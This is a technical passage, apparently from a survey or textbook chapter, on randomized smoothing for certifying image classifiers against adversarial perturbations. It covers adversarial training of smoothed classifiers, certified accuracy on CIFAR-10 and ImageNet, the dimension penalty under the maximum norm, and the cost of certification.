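A 99.9% confidence level allows up to one false certificate per thousand images on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this rate rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more noisy copies of each image. The second point is weaker than the first, because if the classifier gives every copy the same label, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. The guarantee remains probabilistic however many copies are used.

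### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network recognises noisy images. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√m, so for moderately large σ the noisy images look nothing like those in an ordinary training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the network on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. This training gave a single network almost no protection against PGD attacks, but smoothing adds a vote over noisy copies of the image, which provides the certificate.

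Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, train the network against attacks on the smoothed classifier itself. If F_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y, their attack tries to raise the loss

$$-\log\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\,F_y(z+u+v).$$

With the cross-entropy loss L, F_y equals exp(−L), so this is the soft maximum formula at temperature 1 with the signs reversed, which makes it a soft minimum over the noise. It gives the most weight to the noisy copies that the network still classifies well, which suits an attacker who wants to win a vote. Cohen and colleagues had earlier attacked the average loss over the noise, with little success. An attack can raise that average by making the network more confidently wrong on copies it already mislabels, which wins no more votes.

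For each batch, the training works as follows:

1. Draw N Gaussian noise vectors for each image.
2. Take a few gradient steps within a Euclidean ball to raise the smoothed loss, with the same noise vectors at every step.
3. Add the N noise vectors to the resulting adversarial image, and update the network on all N copies.

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues used one to eight noise vectors and up to ten gradient steps, so the largest setting takes 88 forward and backward passes per image. On ImageNet they used one noise vector (N = 1) and one or two steps. The smoothed loss is then the ordinary loss on one noisy copy of the image, so the ImageNet training was in effect ordinary adversarial training on noisy images.

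The sampled loss is biased because it is the logarithm of an average, but the bias did little harm. Larger N tended to give higher certified accuracy, and attacks on the finished classifier did not improve noticeably beyond 128 draws. The weight collapse that affects the soft maximum at low temperatures doesn't arise here, because the gradient steps search for u and the random draws only estimate an average of numbers between 0 and 1 at a fixed temperature.

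Salman and colleagues also tried an unbiased estimate that needs only forward passes:

$$\nabla_z\,\mathbb{E}_v F_y(z+v)=\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\,F_y(z+v)\right].$$

The resulting attack was weak, and they suspected that the variance was too high, which a short calculation supports. If a base classifier outputs only 0 or 1, then at a point where the vote is even, the smoothed probability can change by at most 0.4/σ per unit of distance. The sampling error of a gradient estimate from N draws is about √(m/2N)/σ. Reducing that error to the size of the steepest possible gradient takes about πm draws, which is 9,700 for CIFAR-10 and 470,000 for ImageNet. The required N grows with m here because the estimate must recover a direction in m dimensions instead of a single number.

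### Certified accuracy on images

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an adversary limited to a Euclidean radius of 1 can change one pixel value by the full range, or a thousand pixel values by about 8/255 each. The table compares plain noise training with the method of Salman and colleagues. Each entry is the result for the best classifier at that radius, so no single classifier reaches all the figures in a column.

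| Data set | Euclidean radius | Noise training | Adversarial training of the smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 7% | 18% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 9% | 17% |

Pre-training on ImageNet and using unlabelled images raised the first CIFAR-10 figure further, from 73% to 81%, but made little difference at radii of 1.0 and above. Both papers tested only 500 ImageNet images, so their ImageNet results have a standard error of about two percentage points.

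Certifying larger radii requires stronger noise, which reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the noise-trained classifier labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 29% at radius 1.5 but zero at radius 2, because 100,000 draws cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ, which is about 1.91 here. The opening table in the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 under σ = 0.5. Their appendix lists it under σ = 1, which must be right, so the matching accuracy on unperturbed images is 44%, not the 57% in the opening table.

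Several groups later improved the base classifier by putting a diffusion model in front of the network to remove the noise, as *LipNeXt* notes. The theorem still applies because a denoiser followed by a network is also a base classifier. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with a denoiser and a classifier that other researchers had trained.

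*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both data sets, with certification nearly ten times as fast. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a local linear approximation of the network. If the approximation is inaccurate, a radius that is correct for it may not hold for the network. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming nothing about the base classifier.

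### The maximum norm and the factor √m

The usual perturbation set for images is a cube, the ball of the maximum norm. A cube of half-width r has corners at distance r√m from its centre, so a Euclidean certificate of radius R covers only changes of up to R/√m per pixel value. The table shows the best case with σ = 0.5, in which all 100,000 draws agree and the Euclidean radius is 1.91 in every row.

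| Data set | m | Certified change per input value | Usual test radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-column table | 8 | 0.67 | 0.3 (largest on Avila) |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.068 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.034 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0049 | 0.016 (4/255) |

The conversion still gives good results for small changes. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes of 2/255, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier method. The usual 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74, at which their certified accuracy is about 25%. The leading adversarially trained networks score over 70% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy is an upper limit, but the gap is wide. On ImageNet, 4/255 corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 6.09. With σ of at most 1 and 100,000 draws, none of these classifiers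 can certify any image at that radius.

Might another kind of noise do better? Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that it cannot help much if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. Their result covers every norm

$$\|u\|_k=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m|u_j|^k\Big)^{1/k}$$

with k above 2. The Euclidean norm has k = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as k grows. The largest radius that anyone can certify from the class probabilities shrinks as 1/m^(1/2−1/k), which is 1/√m for the maximum norm.

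The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixel values, which is the linear test loss apart from a factor of m. The noise gives this sum a standard deviation of σ√m. An adversary who adds e to every pixel value raises the sum by em, so an e of a few times σ/√m is enough to cross a boundary a few standard deviations away. For large m, the sum is close to normally distributed whatever the noise on each pixel, so changing the shape of the noise gains little. At P_A = 0.99, the theorem caps the maximum-norm radius at 7.1σ/√m, and Gaussian noise already achieves 2.3σ/√m.

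Uniform noise does much worse. If the noise fills an m-dimensional cube of half-width b, the certified radius in the maximum norm is below 2b/m, because two such cubes shifted by e along every axis share only a fraction (1 − e/2b)^m of their volume. On CIFAR-10 with b = 8/255, this bound is about 1/200 of one intensity level in an 8-bit image, so the uniform draws in the Avila experiment would be useless for certifying images by a vote.

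Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow noise that is correlated across pixels. Any noise that gives a certificate for every possible base classifier must look nearly the same after each permitted shift, since otherwise some classifier could detect the shift and change its output. For the maximum norm, they show that the noise variance must therefore grow in proportion to m for at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √m is "almost an optimal" approach.

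That is true of the growth rate, but the constant in the lower bound is much smaller than the one for Gaussian noise. For ImageNet at 4/255, with a gap of 0.5 between the probabilities of the top two classes, the lower bound requires a typical noise level of only 0.30 per pixel value, whereas Gaussian noise would need σ = 9.0. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out correlated noise up to 30 times weaker than Gaussian noise, though to my knowledge nobody has found any that works for every classifier.

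### Replies that use the structure of images

The limits account for every base classifier, including ones that depend on all pixel values equally, but real images have more structure. Cohen and colleagues point out that a picture at higher resolution stays recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. If the object is still recognisable in the small version, σ can be four times as large for the big version. The Euclidean radius and the square root of m then both grow by a factor of four, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

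The √m penalty is thus severe only when the label depends on fine detail that the noise would hide. The classifier can also do the averaging itself. If it shrinks an ImageNet photograph to 32 by 32 pixels by averaging before the noise is added, an adversary who changes each original pixel value by at most 4/255 also changes each averaged value by at most 4/255. The required Euclidean radius falls from 6.09 to 0.87, which can be certified at σ = 0.5, but the network then has to recognise a thousand kinds of object from very small, noisy pictures.

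Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, review two more general replies. The first assumes that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface and projects the data onto fewer dimensions, which can also reduce computation. The second, double sampling randomized smoothing, also measures the top class's probability under a second, truncated noise distribution. The extra information can support a Euclidean radius that grows as √m, which would cancel the penalty in the maximum norm. This is consistent with the limits above, which assume that the user knows only the class probabilities under one noise distribution. But the second method requires more computation, and Kumari and colleagues judge that most work on the dimension problem remains theoretical.

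### Discarding noisy copies

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest, which can also make the certificate false. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then certify a radius within which the label changes.

Suppose a system discards 90% of the copies and labels 90% of the rest A and 10% B. The theorem concerns fixed regions of the input space. The region where a copy is kept and labeled A has probability 0.09, and the corresponding region for B has probability 0.01, so the valid radius is 0.49σ. Putting 0.9 into the formula instead would give 1.28σ, which the theorem does not justify.

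Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional case in which the usual formula certifies a distance of 0.19 even though the label changes at 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives exactly 0.10. They also found that labels changed inside the naively computed radii of a published filter for a learned model.

The usual formula remains valid if we discard every noisy image outside a convex region, such as the cube where all pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Using this cube is impractical in high dimension, however. At σ = 0.5, each pixel value stays in range with probability at most 0.68, so on CIFAR-10 fewer than one draw in 10^509 would be kept. Clipping out-of-range values instead discards no draws and leaves the certificate valid.

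For some filters with a non-convex region, Khilji and colleagues instead bounded the spread of the surviving noise, which let them certify more images than they could with the corrected count. Their results concern whether certificates are valid and do not remove the factor of √m.

### The cost of each prediction

Sampled robust training does its sampling before the model is deployed, whereas a smoothed classifier needs many passes through the network for every image it labels. Using 100,000 draws per image on one consumer graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take about 64 days.

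A prediction without a new certificate takes much less computation, and with 100 draws it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. The procedure labelled 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%, where the vote was too close to identify the winner confidently. With 10,000 draws it abstained on 1%, but accuracy rose only to 69%, because the smoothed classifier gets most of the newly labelled images wrong. An adversary can cause abstentions. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can't change the smoothed classifier's true answer, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that 100 draws are too few to identify the winner.

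Kumari and colleagues list several ways to reduce the computation, such as choosing the number of draws for each image separately or accepting a smaller average radius. They warn that making the network smaller or less precise changes the model, so the original guarantees may no longer hold. The theorem still applies to the smaller network, but certifying it requires new draws. Incremental randomized smoothing reduces this work by reusing information from the original network's certification.
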